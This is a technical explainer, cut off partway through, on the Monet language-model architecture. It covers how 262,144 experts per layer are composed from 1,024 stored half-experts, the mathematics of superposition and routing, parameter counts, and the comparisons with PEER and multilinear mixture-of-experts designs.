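# Monet: a language model built from 262,144 composed experts per layer

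## Why build a language model from very many small experts

Monet (short for Mixture of Monosemantic Experts for Transformers) is a design for large language models. In an ordinary language model, nobody can point to the part that holds knowledge of chemistry or French. Park, Ahn and colleagues (2025), in *Monet*, tried to build a model in which somebody could. They divided much of the neural network into tiny subnetworks, or experts, with 262,144 in each layer, and trained the model so that each expert would deal with one recognisable subject. A researcher could then see which subjects the model draws on for a given text, and remove a subject by switching off its experts. The design builds on a theory about why ordinary networks are so hard to interpret, and on earlier engineering work by others.

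### Neurons that respond to several things

Nearly every large language model is a transformer. It takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token by a list of a few thousand numbers, the token's hidden state, which a stack of layers revises one after another. Each layer does two jobs. An attention step moves information between tokens, and then a feedforward layer processes each token by itself. The feedforward layer is a small network with a short formula:

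FFN(x) = V σ(U x)

Here x is the hidden state, U and V are matrices of parameters (trained numbers), and σ is a simple function such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. The intermediate values σ(U x) are the layer's neurons. Neuron i measures how well x matches uᵢ, the i-th row of U, and adds a fixed vector vᵢ to the output in proportion to the match. The layer's output is therefore the sum of σ(uᵢ·x) vᵢ over all neurons. According to *Mixture of A Million Experts* (Xu Owen He, 2024), these layers store much of a model's factual knowledge and contain two-thirds of a transformer's parameters.

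Some neurons in language models respond to a single concept and are called monosemantic. Most, though, seem to be polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated concepts. This makes it hard to take a model apart by switching off neurons, because switching off a neuron that serves both chemistry and baseball damages both.

The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) worked out in detail. A feature is some property of the input, such as "this text is in German", and the paper treats each feature as a direction in the space of neuron activations. A space with n dimensions has room for only n directions at exact right angles, but the number of directions at nearly right angles grows exponentially with n. A layer can therefore hold many more features than it has neurons, if it can tolerate some interference.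 Interference means that when one feature is active, others look faintly active too. This is less of a problem for rare features, because two of them are seldom active together. Language has many rare features, and Elhage and colleagues point out that language models store information about people so obscure that their names must appear less than once in a million tokens.

The effect appears in networks small enough to inspect completely. One such network had 40 neurons and had to compute the absolute values of 100 input features. Each neuron served a single feature when every feature was present in every input, and also when each feature appeared in 30% of inputs. When features appeared less often than that, some neurons began to serve several features, which makes them polysemantic. When each feature appeared in one input in a thousand, all 40 neurons were highly polysemantic, and the network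 covered more features than it could have with one per neuron.

It is less certain that full-sized models do the same thing for the same reason. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a long survey of the field, still lists superposition among the field's core hypotheses. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes rival explanations, pointing out that rotating a set of perpendicular feature directions makes neurons polysemantic without any crowding, and that polysemantic units also appear in models with spare capacity. Nobody has measured how much each cause contributes in a trained model. This matters for Monet because supplying more units fixes crowding but would not obviously fix the other causes.

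### Reading the features afterwards

If superposition is the trouble, one can either train a model that doesn't have it or take an ordinary model and work out afterwards which directions its features occupy. (Elhage and colleagues also mention hybrids of the two.) Most of the effort has gone into the second approach, and its main tool is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE. This is a separate network that researchers train on the activations of a finished model, whose own parameters stay frozen. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) gives the standard form:

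z = f(W h + b),  ĥ = g(W′ z + b′)

The vector h holds the model's activations at some layer. The first step turns h into a much longer vector z, and the second rebuilds an approximation ĥ of h from z; f and g are activation functions. Training pushes ĥ towards h while keeping all but a few entries of z at zero. Each entry of z is a candidate feature. A researcher can look up the texts that activate it most, or change its value and see what the model does. The method works reasonably well for reading the model's activations. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reports features that were more interpretable and monosemantic than those from comparable methods. Finding them took a small fraction of the compute needed to train the model.

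The first of Park and colleagues' two complaints about SAEs is reconstruction error. The rebuilt activations ĥ never quite equal the originals h, so running the model on ĥ carries the error through all the later layers. The SAE also learns from different text than the model did, so it may represent features that matter to the model only weakly. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* gives this complaint some support. It finds that larger SAEs mostly fail on the same contexts as smaller ones, and that about half of the error vector is linearly predictable from the original activations, which would not be true of random noise.

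An SAE's reconstruction error affects the model only when the rebuilt activations replace the real ones. Using an SAE only to inspect a model leaves the model unchanged, which Elhage and colleagues counted as the chief advantage of analyzing a model after training. Monet's designers want to intervene on the model as well as inspect it, so the error matters for their purposes.

Park and colleagues also object that researchers often steered models by turning SAE features up or down without checking how this affected performance on unrelated tasks, and that the effects on open-ended text were largely unknown. This objection is about missing tests, which is weaker than evidence of harm. They run one such test themselves when they prune school subjects, using Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs, for comparison.

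### Splitting the layer into experts

The alternative is to train a model without superposition from the start. Elhage and colleagues expected an ordinary model to lose most of its features this way, because it has a fixed number of neurons and each feature would need its own. But they noticed that the scarce resource is computation, not neurons. Neurons that deal with German are idle on French text. If a model could skip the arithmetic for idle neurons, it could have many more neurons for the same amount of computation, and much of the reason for features to share neurons would go away.

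A kind of network that skips idle parts already existed: the mixture of experts. It replaces the single feedforward layer with N smaller feedforward networks, the experts, each with its own pair of matrices:

Eᵢ(x) = Vᵢ σ(Uᵢ x)

A router decides which experts to use for each token. It holds one learned vector wᵢ, a key, for every expert, and compares each key with the hidden state by taking the product wᵢ·x. It keeps the k experts with the highest results and converts those results into routing scores gᵢ, positive weights that add up to one. (The conversion is the softmax function.) The output of the layer is the weighted sum over those k experts:

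MoE(x) = Σ gᵢ Eᵢ(x), over the top k experts

Suppose a layer has eight experts and k is 2. If the two highest match scores are 2.0 and 1.0, those experts get routing scores of about 0.73 and 0.27, and the layer doesn't run the other six for this token.

Elhage and colleagues predicted that mixture-of-experts models would have less superposition, but did not recommend them as the way forward. The difficulty is that these models usually have too few experts. Mixtral, an open model released in December 2023, has eight per layer, and Xu Owen He used 128 as the standard for the conventional design, in which every expert is as big as a full feedforward layer. A language model has to handle far more than 128 subjects, so each expert ends up with unrelated ones, however the router assigns them. Park and colleagues call this knowledge hybridity, following earlier work on the DeepSeekMoE model. Switching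 off one of eight experts to remove chemistry would therefore remove a lot of unrelated knowledge too.

There is evidence that even conventional experts are cleaner inside than this suggests. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) tests how well a simple classifier can detect a concept from a single neuron. The classifier was often nearly perfect inside the experts of ordinary mixture-of-experts models, but in models without experts it did poorly and needed to combine many neurons. Elhage and colleagues seem to have been right about the direction of the effect. But this finding is about individual neurons, while the router selects whole experts, and an expert made of thousands of clean neurons can still cover thousands of unrelated things. For each expert to stand for one concept, the experts have to be small, and the model needs a great many of them.

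### A million experts, and the memory they need

Earlier work on scaling had found that, for the same total computation, a mixture-of-experts model predicts text better when it activates many small experts instead of a few large ones. Xu Owen He, at Google DeepMind, had already built on this finding with a design called PEER (parameter efficient expert retrieval). His aim was better prediction, not interpretability. PEER shrinks each expert to a single neuron, the smallest possible size, so U and V become two vectors, u and v. A layer has 1,024 × 1,024 = 1,048,576 experts. Eight routers, or routing heads, work in parallel, and each picks 16 experts from the shared pool, so a token uses 128 of them.

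"Mixture of a Million Experts" compares PEER with several other kinds of model trained on the same computing budget. It measures their perplexity on C4, a large collection of web text; lower perplexity means better prediction. At the larger of the two budgets tested, the ordinary model reached 18.31, the model with 128 large experts 17.12, and PEER 16.45.

Finding the best 16 out of a million experts for every token would normally be hopeless, because the router would have to compare the token with a million keys. PEER borrows a trick from Lample, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2019), in *Large Memory Layers with Product Keys*. Instead of a million separate keys, the layer stores two lists of 1,024 half-keys. Joining any half-key from the first list to any half-key from the second gives a full key, which makes 1,024 × 1,024 combinations. The search then goes like this:

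1. A small network turns the hidden state into a query, and the router cuts the query into two halves.
2. It compares the first half with the first list and the second half with the second list, and keeps the best 16 from each.
3. It forms the 16 × 16 = 256 possible pairs, adds the two half-scores of each pair, and keeps the best 16 pairs.

The shortcut finds the same top 16 pairs as a full search. A pair's score is the sum of its two half-scores. If a half-key is outside the best 16 on its own list, combining its partner with each of those 16 gives 16 higher-scoring pairs, so no pair containing it has to be in the final 16. Lample and colleagues estimate that, for a million keys, the method reduces the computation about a thousandfold. The full set of keys never has to be stored in memory, which is one reason *Memory Layers at Scale* (2024) also adopted the method.

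But product keys compress only the index. Each expert must still be stored separately in memory, and Park and colleagues calculate how much space this takes. In a model whose hidden state has 2,048 numbers, each one-neuron expert needs two vectors of that length, u and v, for a total of 4,096 parameters. A layer with 1,048,576 experts therefore holds about 4.3 billion parameters, regardless of the number of routing heads, since they all share one pool of experts. A model with 24 such layers would need 103 billion parameters for its experts alone, or about 206 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, while using only about 1.3 billion parameters on any one token. With 262,144 experts per layer, as in Monet, the experts would still need almost 26 billion parameters.

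In his own experiments, He avoided the problem by putting PEER in only one layer, in the middle of the network. That is fine for efficiency research but close to useless for someone who wants to find and remove all of a model's knowledge of a subject, because the other layers still store part of that knowledge in ordinary polysemantic neurons.

### What Monet's designers claim

Monet is an attempt to put tiny experts in every layer without storing each one separately. It stores half-experts and pairs them up, much as product keys pair up half-keys, so the number of parameters grows with the square root of the number of experts. Jungwoo Park of Korea University and Young Jin Ahn of KAIST, a South Korean research university, contributed equally, and Kee-Eung Kim of KAIST and Jaewoo Kang of Korea University were the senior authors. Park and Kang also belong to the company AIGEN Sciences. Park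 and colleagues posted the first version on 5 December 2024, presented the work at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2025, and last revised it on 11 June 2025.

Besides the memory saving, the Monet paper claims that individual experts specialise in single concepts and that different groups of experts hold different knowledge, with little overlap. It also claims that pruning the right experts, by setting their routing scores to zero, removes the model's knowledge of a school subject or programming language, or its toxic speech, "without degrading general performance".

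The memory claim is arithmetic that anyone can check from the formulas. The other claims depend on experiments, and some could be true while others are false. Pruning thousands of experts at once might remove most of a model's knowledge of chemistry even if none of them stood for a single concept. An expert could also have a clear meaning even if removing it made little difference to what the model can do. Park and colleagues released their code and trained models, so other researchers can test each claim separately.

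## How 1,024 stored pieces make 262,144 experts

Each layer of Monet stores 1,024 half-experts in two groups of 512. Any half-expert from the first group can join any half-expert from the second, and each pair counts as one expert, which makes 512 × 512 = 262,144 experts. Monet pairs the weights themselves, whereas PEER pairs only the routers' keys. Park and colleagues built two versions of the design, which split an expert in different places.

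### Cutting between the two layers

Horizontal decomposition (HD) cuts between an expert's input layer, which computes its neurons, and its output layer, which turns them into an output. The first store holds 512 input layers, or bottom pieces, and the second holds 512 output layers, or top pieces. Expert (i, j) consists of bottom piece i and top piece j:

Eᵢⱼ(x) = Vⱼ σ(Uᵢ x + b¹ᵢ) + b²ⱼ

This is the usual formula for an expert, except that U and V have different indices. The b's are biases, trained constants that the layer adds. The superscripts 1 and 2 label the store and are not powers. The numbers from here on are for the model with 1.4 billion parameters, in which the hidden state x has 2,048 entries and each expert has 16 neurons. Uᵢ is therefore a 16 by 2,048 matrix and Vⱼ is a 2,048 by 16 matrix. σ is a ReLU with its output squared.

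The routers work in halves too. Each of the eight routing heads has one key for every bottom piece and one for every top piece. Head h keeps the best k of the 512 bottom pieces and gives them scores g¹ₕᵢ that add up to one. It does the same for the top pieces, independently, and gets scores g²ₕⱼ. The routing score of a pair is the product of the two:

gₕᵢⱼ = g¹ₕᵢ g²ₕⱼ

PEER adds the half-scores of a pair before applying the softmax, but gets almost the same result. The exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials, so a softmax over all k × k sums would equal the product of two separate softmaxes. Monet's rule is therefore PEER's rule without the final cut from k² pairs to k. Skipping that cut lets the scores factor into a part that depends on i and a part that depends on j, so the layer needs little memory and computation. It also ties the experts to one another, which has a drawback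 discussed below.

### Reordering the sum

The layer's output is the sum of all expert outputs, each multiplied by its routing score, over all heads. If every piece that a head did not select gets a score of zero, the sums can run over all 512 pieces of each kind:

HD(x) = Σₕ Σᵢ Σⱼ g¹ₕᵢ g²ₕⱼ [ Vⱼ σ(Uᵢ x + b¹ᵢ) + b²ⱼ ]

In this form the calculation has 8 × 262,144 terms for every token in every layer. But Vⱼ does not depend on h or i, so it can move outside both of those sums. The bias b²ⱼ meets the index i only through the scores g¹ₕᵢ, and these add up to one, so they drop out. What remains is:

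HD(x) = Σⱼ Vⱼ [ Σₕ g²ₕⱼ ( Σᵢ g¹ₕᵢ σ(Uᵢ x + b¹ᵢ) ) ] + Σⱼ b²ⱼ ( Σₕ g²ₕⱼ )

Working from the innermost bracket outwards gives a procedure in four steps:

1. Compute the neurons aᵢ = σ(Uᵢ x + b¹ᵢ) of all 512 bottom pieces. This gives 512 × 16 = 8,192 values.
2. For each head, take the average of the 512 lists aᵢ, weighted by that head's bottom scores. The result is one list sₕ of 16 numbers per head.
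3. For each top piece j, add up the eight lists sₕ, weighted by the scores that the heads gave to piece j. The result is a list tⱼ of 16 numbers.
4. Multiply each tⱼ by its matrix Vⱼ and add everything up, including the biases.

These steps give exactly the same result as the long sum without assembling any expert or requiring the 262,144 pair scores. Each head only has to store 512 + 512 = 1,024 half-scores. The two routing steps in the middle take about 131,000 multiplications per token, compared with 33.6 million for the matrices in the first and last steps.

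Steps 1 and 4, however, use all the pieces, including those with a score of zero. Park and colleagues call this dense routing. A conventional mixture of experts saves computation by spreading its experts over many devices and sending each token only to the experts it needs. That is impractical with 262,144 experts and a different selection for every token, so Monet does the arithmetic for idle neurons too.

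### Four experts worked out by hand

A toy layer with two bottom pieces, two top pieces and one routing head shows why both methods give the same result. Suppose the hidden state is x = (2, 1), each expert has one neuron, and all biases are zero.

Bottom piece 1 has the weights (1, 0). Its match with x is 2, which the squared ReLU turns into 4. Bottom piece 2 has the weights (0, 1), so its match is 1 and its neuron also has the value 1. The top pieces are V₁ = (1, 0) and V₂ = (1, 3). Suppose the head gives the bottom pieces scores of 0.75 and 0.25, and the top pieces scores of 0.4 and 0.6. The long way is to compute all four experts:

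| Expert | Output | Routing score | Output × score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 4 × (1, 0) = (4, 0) | 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.30 | (1.20, 0) |
| (1, 2) | 4 × (1, 3) = (4, 12) | 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.45 | (1.80, 5.40) |
| (2, 1) | 1 × (1, 0) = (1, 0) | 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.10 | (0.10, 0) |
| (2, 2) | 1 × (1, 3) = (1, 3) | 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.15 | (0.15, 0.45) |

The last column adds up to (3.25, 5.85).

The short way starts by taking the weighted average of the neurons, 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 1 = 3.25. Top piece 1 receives 0.4 × 3.25 = 1.30 and top piece 2 receives 0.6 × 3.25 = 1.95. The output is 1.30 × (1, 0) + 1.95 × (1, 3) = (3.25, 5.85), as before. This saves little computation with two pieces of each kind, but with 512 of each, the short way handles 1,024 pieces instead of 262,144 experts.

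### Counting the parameters

Each bottom or top piece has 16 × 2,048 = 32,768 weights, so the 1,024 pieces in a layer have about 33.6 million. An expert consists of one bottom piece and one top piece, or 65,536 weights, so storing all 262,144 experts separately would take 17.2 billion weights per layer. Composition therefore reduces storage by a factor of 512. Over the model's 24 layers, the pieces have 805 million weights in total, compared with 412 billion if every expert were stored separately.

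The same arithmetic works for the other two sizes that Park and colleagues trained. All three models have 262,144 experts per layer.

| Model | Hidden state | Neurons per expert | Stored weights per layer | If every expert stood alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 850M | 1,536 | 12 | 18.9 million | 9.7 billion |
| 1.4B | 2,048 | 16 | 33.6 million | 17.2 billion |
| 4.1B | 3,072 | 24 | 75.5 million | 38.7 billion |

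In general, N experts with m neurons each, on a hidden state with d entries, take 2√N·m·d weights instead of the 2N·m·d needed to store each expert separately. The number of parameters therefore grows with the square root of the number of experts, as claimed. Doubling the size of both stores would double the weights and quadruple the number of experts.

The biases and routers add a smaller number of parameters. The biases add about a million per layer. Each router needs 2 × 8 × 512 = 8,192 keys, and four consecutive layers share one router to reduce the number of parameters. The published formula for PEER compares each key with half of the hidden state, but the sizes that Park and colleagues report for Monet fit keys of the full length. A variant with a router in every layer has 18 more routers and 302 million more parameters. That is 16.8 million per router, which matches 8,192 keys of 2,048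 numbers. The six routers of the standard model therefore account for about 101 million of its 1.4 billion parameters.

The 33.6 million weights make up the two matrices of an ordinary feedforward layer with 8,192 neurons. The 512 bottom pieces, stacked on top of each other, form a matrix with 8,192 rows, and the top pieces, placed side by side, form one with 8,192 columns. The number of neurons is four times the size of the hidden state, a standard proportion that the smaller and larger models share. Monet adds routers that determine how the two halves of the layer connect.

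### An ordinary layer with its neurons moved around

In *Monet: Mixture of Monosemantic Experts for Transformers Explained*, a post on the LessWrong forum, Caleb Maresca used this observation to reinterpret HD as a standard feedforward layer with two changes. Most of its neurons have to be off, and the values of the others move to a different place in the hidden layer before the layer applies its output weights.

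Maresca's example is a layer of eight neurons, with four bottom pieces and four top pieces of two neurons each. In expert (1, 3), the first bottom piece computes the values of neurons 1 and 2. These values then move to the positions of neurons 5 and 6, which belong to the third top piece, and only the output weights attached to those positions act on them.

The four-step procedure makes this reading exact. For each pair (i, j), add up the routing scores over the eight heads, and call the result Pᵢⱼ:

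Pᵢⱼ = Σₕ g¹ₕᵢ g²ₕⱼ

These pair weights form a 512 by 512 table, P. Together, steps 2 and 3 give top piece j the input tⱼ = Σᵢ Pᵢⱼ aᵢ. In an ordinary layer, P has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so each bottom piece passes its neurons only to its own partner. In Monet, the routers compute a new P for every token.

But they can't write just any P. The scores of one head form a table in which every row is a multiple of every other row, which mathematicians call a matrix of rank 1. Adding up eight such tables gives a matrix of rank 8 at most. The diagonal table of an ordinary layer has rank 512. So although HD stores the same weights as an ordinary layer, it can't reproduce what that layer does with them. For any one token, what the 8,192 neurons computed has to reach the top pieces through eight averages of 16 numbers each, 128 numbers in total. An ordinary layer would pass on all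 8,192. (The hidden state has a second influence on the output through the routing scores, which decide where those 128 numbers go.)

Maresca argues that the two changes explain why Monet's experts are interpretable. Forced sparsity makes each piece specialise, and reshuffling restores some of the flexibility lost to sparsity, because a bottom piece can work with any of 512 top pieces. This is a plausible interpretation of the formulas, but not an experimental result. Testing it would require a model with the same sparsity but fixed partners. Park and colleagues' ablations varied the weight of two extra training losses and the number of layers that share a router, so they don't separate the effects of sparsity and reshuffling.

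### Cutting down the middle

Vertical decomposition (VD) splits the expert the other way. It leaves both layers in place and divides each of them into a left and a right part. Left half-expert i has 8 of the expert's 16 neurons and writes the first 1,024 entries of the output. Right half-expert j has the other 8 neurons and writes the last 1,024 entries. Each half writes its part of the output from all 16 neurons, its own and its partner's, so the output weights fall into four blocks:

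Eᵢⱼ(x) = [V¹¹ᵢ V¹²ᵢ ; V²¹ⱼ V²²ⱼ] σ( [U¹ᵢ ; U²ⱼ] x + [b¹¹ᵢ ; b²¹ⱼ] ) + [b¹²ᵢ ; b²²ⱼ]

A semicolon here starts a new row of blocks. The formula is easier to read with names for the neurons. Let pᵢ = σ(U¹ᵢ x + b¹¹ᵢ) be the eight left neurons and qⱼ = σ(U²ⱼ x + b²¹ⱼ) the eight right ones. Then the expert computes:

first half of the output = V¹¹ᵢ pᵢ + V¹²ᵢ qⱼ + b¹²ᵢ

second half of the output = V²¹ⱼ pᵢ + V²²ⱼ qⱼ + b²²ⱼ

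VD has the same number of weights as HD. Its 1,024 input blocks have 8 × 2,048 weights each, and its 2,048 output blocks have 1,024 × 8 each, for a total of 33.6 million.

The layer's output comes from multiplying each of the six terms by the routing scores and summing over heads and pairs, as in HD. The left-to-left term, for example, is initially Σₕ Σᵢ Σⱼ g¹ₕᵢ g²ₕⱼ V¹¹ᵢ pᵢ. The index j occurs only in g²ₕⱼ, and those scores add up to one, so the term simplifies to Σᵢ (Σₕ g¹ₕᵢ) V¹¹ᵢ pᵢ, which doesn't depend on the right half-experts. The table gives all six terms, with Gᵢ for the total score Σₕ g¹ₕᵢ of left half-expert i and Hⱼ for the total score Σₕ g²ₕⱼ of right half-expert j.

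| Term | Formula | Depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Left neurons to first half | Σᵢ Gᵢ V¹¹ᵢ pᵢ | i only |
| Right neurons to first half | Σᵢ V¹²ᵢ Σₕ g¹ₕᵢ (Σⱼ g²ₕⱼ qⱼ) | the pair |
| Bias of first half | Σᵢ Gᵢ b¹²ᵢ | i only |
| Left neurons to second half | Σⱼ V²¹ⱼ Σₕ g²ₕⱼ (Σᵢ g¹ₕᵢ pᵢ) | the pair |
| Right neurons to second half | Σⱼ Hⱼ V²²ⱼ qⱼ | j only |
| Bias of second half | Σⱼ Hⱼ b²²ⱼ | j only |

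Park and colleagues call the left-to-left and right-to-right terms straightflow. Each is an ordinary mixture of 512 small experts with eight neurons each, a design that predates Monet, and involves no pairing. Only the two crossflow terms connect the two stores.

Suppose each half-expert has a single neuron, and consider only the first entry of the output. Left half-expert 1 has a neuron with the value 4 and the output weights V¹¹ = 1 and V¹² = 2. The two right half-experts have neurons with the values 1 and 9. Expert (1, 1) then outputs 1 × 4 + 2 × 1 = 6, and expert (1, 2) outputs 1 × 4 + 2 × 9 = 22. The left neuron contributes 4 to both results. In the real model, the left half's contribution would be the same in all 512 experts that contain it.

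In Maresca's terms, VD is the sum of a sparse feedforward layer, in which each piece keeps its own output weights, and a reshuffled layer like HD. The first part avoids HD's bottleneck because it doesn't average the selected pieces' neurons together before applying the output weights. This might be why VD had a higher average score than HD across eight benchmarks at all three model sizes, both with and without worked examples in the prompt. Park and colleagues report this difference but don't test what causes it.

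The same property is a drawback for interpreting the experts. Half of the output weights in a VD expert belong to terms that don't depend on how the pieces are paired. To that extent, the layer has 1,024 experts rather than 262,144. How much these terms contribute to the output depends on the trained weights.

### How independent the experts are

Whichever way the experts are split, expert (i, j) shares its first half with 511 other experts and its second half with another 511. The layer stores 33,554,432 weights for 262,144 experts, or 128 per expert. Each expert uses 65,536 weights, so the experts can't all differ from one another in arbitrary ways.

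HD shows the consequence most clearly. The 512 experts that contain bottom piece i all have the same 16 neurons, with the same values on every token. They differ only in what they write when those neurons are on. If all 262,144 experts stood for different concepts, each half-expert would have to serve 512 concepts, and would be polysemantic unless those concepts had something in common. The meaning of an expert would then lie in the combination, in the way that a digit in a two-digit number means little without the other. A pair can be more specific than either half. If one half-expert were active on text about rivers and another on text about law, an expert made of the two could specialise in water rights. (This example is invented.)

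That also sets Monet apart from Elhage and colleagues' remedy for crowding, which was to add neurons. A Monet layer of this size has 8,192 distinct neurons, as many as the ordinary layer it replaces. It has many more combinations, and its routers allow only a few to be active at a time. PEER follows Elhage's remedy more closely, since its million neurons are all separate, but with 33.6 million weights per layer it could have only 8,192 one-neuron experts. For the same memory, Monet has more experts than PEER, and Maresca considers them much more flexible. Only experiments can show whether they are also cleaner, because nothing in the formulas stops the model from packing unrelated concepts into shared halves.

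Sharing also limits which experts can be active together. Maresca points out that a head using experts (i, j) and (i′, j′) has to select both first halves and both second halves, which also selects (i, j′) and (i′, j). In the toy layer above, suppose the right output for a token combines only experts (1, 1) and (2, 2), in equal parts. That output is the average of (4, 0) and (1, 3), which is (2.5, 1.5). But if the head gives every piece a score of 0.5, all four experts get a weight of 0.25, and the output is (2.5, 3.75). The second entry is 2.5 times the correct value because expert (1, 2) is also active.

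No choice of scores avoids this. Within a head, any four experts at the corners of such a rectangle obey the rule

gᵢⱼ × gᵢ′ⱼ′ = gᵢⱼ′ × gᵢ′ⱼ

because both sides multiply the same four half-scores. In the table of toy experts, 0.30 × 0.15 and 0.45 × 0.10 are both 0.045. So if both wanted experts have substantial scores, at least one of the unwanted ones does as well.

Using several heads avoids the problem. One head can select (1, 1) and another (2, 2), which gives (4, 0) + (1, 3) = (5, 3), exactly twice the desired average. But the 1.4B model has only eight heads, so the rank limit on P means in practice that a token can use at most eight experts with no halves in common while leaving all others at zero. With a ninth, two of the experts would have to share a head, which would also activate the unwanted experts that combine their halves.

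Tokens do seem to use more than eight experts. The example that Park and colleagues published with their code takes the input "City and County of San Francisco" and counts the experts whose first-layer scores, summed over the heads, exceed 0.01. The counts range from 11 for "of" to 102 for "County", with an average of 55 over the seven tokens, one of which marks the start of the text. These are tiny fractions of the 262,144 experts. But if 102 experts come from eight heads, at least one head supplies 13 or more, and the experts that a head selects always form a full grid of rows and columns. Many of the experts active on a token are therefore likely to be active because they fall in the same grid as others. One phrase is too little to show how typical these numbers are.

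All eight heads share the same pool of half-experts, but each head has its own keys. Each expert therefore has eight pairs of keys that can activate it, and nothing in the design makes those pairs respond to the same concept.

When the most active tokens of a Monet expert look coherent, the cause may be the pair or only one of its halves. If it is one half, the hundreds of other experts that share that half would look much the same. Sharing halves also complicates pruning. The routers score halves, so switching off a single pair requires writing out the pair scores that the reordered sum was meant to avoid.

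Another project, described in the LessWrong post *Interpretable by Construction*, builds on both PEER and Monet but gave up sharing weights between experts for a similar reason. Its experts are small and have separate weights, and each is simple enough that one can characterise its function directly. As in PEER, this takes more memory per expert. The models so far have fewer than a billion parameters and less than a day of training on one or two processors, and the post's author says that they are not yet monosemantic. A commenter raised a problem that separate weights do not solve. If a model may use several experts at once, it can store extra meanings in the combinations. For example, one expert alone might mean "dog", another alone "cat", and both together "bird". The author agreed that the project's limit of 12 experts per token in each layer leaves room for such codes, and Monet allows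 dozens.

### Finding an expert by its number

Park and colleagues refer to experts by a single number, such as expert 147,040 for chemical compounds. The example in their published code shows how a pair becomes a number. It writes out the 512 by 512 table of pair scores row by row, counting from zero, so that

expert number = 512 × i + j

Dividing an expert's number by 512 gives i as the quotient and j as the remainder. If the paper follows the numbering in the code, the chemistry expert, number 147,040, is the pair (287, 96), since 147,040 = 512 × 287 + 96.

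The rule makes it easy to find the experts that share a half with a given expert. For expert 147,040, those with the same first half are the 512 consecutive numbers from 146,944 to 147,455. Those with the same second half are spaced 512 apart across the whole range, starting with 96, 608 and 1,120. Experts with consecutive numbers therefore usually share their first half, and experts whose numbers differ by exactly 512 share their second.

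Identifying an expert requires both its number and its routing group, because the layers are divided into six groups. The chemistry expert belongs to group 5, which consists of layers 17 to 20. These four layers use the same routing scores but have separate weights, so what the paper calls one expert is four small networks, one in each layer, that always switch on together.

### Experts that share nearly everything

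Monet was not the first design to give experts common weights. Oldfield, Georgopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Multilinear Mixture of Experts*, went further. Their experts are single matrices, and all of them use the same R input directions and the same R output directions. What distinguishes one expert from another is a list of R numbers that say how strongly to connect each input direction with its output direction. For N experts with I inputs and O outputs, the simpler of their two variants needs

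R × (N + I + O)

parameters, where separate matrices would need N × I × O. As in Monet, a reordering of the sums makes it possible to compute the result without ever forming an expert's matrix. In a small language model with 256 experts in every block, the feedforward parts had 57 million parameters, the same as in the ordinary model. Separate experts would have needed 14.5 billion.

Park and colleagues write that this design, like PEER, suffers from parameters that grow linearly with the number of experts. This is true of the basic version, whose parameter formula contains N without a square root, but the growth is much slower than if each expert were stored separately. In an image classifier with R = 512, each additional expert adds 1,280 parameters, of which 768 are its routing key. A separately stored expert in the same classifier requires 769,000, about 600 times as many.

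The statement is wrong for the hierarchical version in the same paper. In that version, each expert has several indices, each with its own router, and the parameters grow with the sum of the index ranges while the number of experts grows with their product. Oldfield and colleagues went from 128 experts to 128 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 8,192 with only 1.4% more parameters (1,084,928 instead of 1,069,568). Two levels of equal size would give the same square-root growth as Monet. They describe the levels as "and" operators, which also fits Monet's pairs. Monet differs not in growth rate but in that its experts are complete two-layer networks, each shares weights with 1,022 others rather than all of them, and it applied the idea to language models at a much larger scale. The hierarchical tests were on images, and classifier accuracy barely changed, from 73.78% with 128 experts to 73.82% with 8,192.

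Experiments with the earlier design also suggest that experts can specialise despite sharing weights, and that they specialise more when there are more of them. Oldfield and colleagues took image classifiers, set the weights of one expert at a time to zero, and recorded which of 1,000 image classes lost accuracy. As they raised the number of experts from 32 to 1,024, the damage from removing an expert became more concentrated on a single class. The results for language were less clear. Some experts had a recognisable theme, such as compound adjectives, but others responded to several. In a model with 2,048 experts per layer, the researchers could steer the text towards the climate or programming by activating chosen experts, but many other experts had no interpretable effect.

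## Training Monet and what it costs against an ordinary model

Monet learns by predicting the next token, like any other language model. The routers' keys and the half-experts start with random values and are trained along with the rest of the model, and nobody assigns subjects to the experts. Park and colleagues made two changes to ordinary training. They simplified how routers select half-experts, to save time, and added two terms to the training objective to influence how the routers spread their scores.

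### A cutoff instead of a ranking

In the formulas so far, each head keeps the best k of 512 half-experts. Doing this exactly requires sorting 512 match scores for every head and every token, and the chips that train language models are much better at multiplying than at sorting. Monet instead keeps every half-expert whose match score is above a cutoff, which must be set so that about k of them pass.

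Monet finds the cutoff with batch normalisation, a standard component that here tracks the mean and standard deviation of each head's match scores over large batches of text. If the scores follow a bell curve, these two numbers are enough to work out where the top k begin. The released code sets k to 32 by default, which is one sixteenth of 512, and the top sixteenth of a bell curve starts 1.53 standard deviations above the mean. For a head whose scores have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, the cutoff is about 4.1. The head discards everything below the cutoff and applies the softmax to the original scores of the rest. If no score reaches the cutoff, the head keeps the single best half-expert.

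The number of half-experts in use can therefore change from token to token, and it averages k only if the bell curve fits. Park and colleagues adapted the idea from BatchTopK, a method for training SAEs that also lets the number of active features vary. They write that it shortens training and maintains performance, but they didn't test this in either of their two ablations.

A cutoff doesn't guarantee that every half-expert gets used. The code computes one mean and one standard deviation per head across all 512 half-experts, so a half-expert whose key matches nothing will fall below the cutoff on every token. Dense routing doesn't help, because the error signal that would change the half-expert's weights is also multiplied by its score of zero. An unselected half-expert takes as much computation as a selected one but learns nothing from the text.

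### Two extra losses

Designers of mixture-of-experts models have long had to deal with routers that favour a few experts. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick, in *Depth scaling and Muon enable balanced expert usage in MoE training*, point out that a badly unbalanced router wastes capacity. The usual remedy is an extra loss, a number that training tries to make small in addition to the prediction error. Monet's version is the uniformity loss. With H heads and 512 half-experts in each store, it is

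L_unif = −(1 / (2 × H × 512)) Σₕ [ Σᵢ ln g¹ₕᵢ + Σⱼ ln g²ₕⱼ ]

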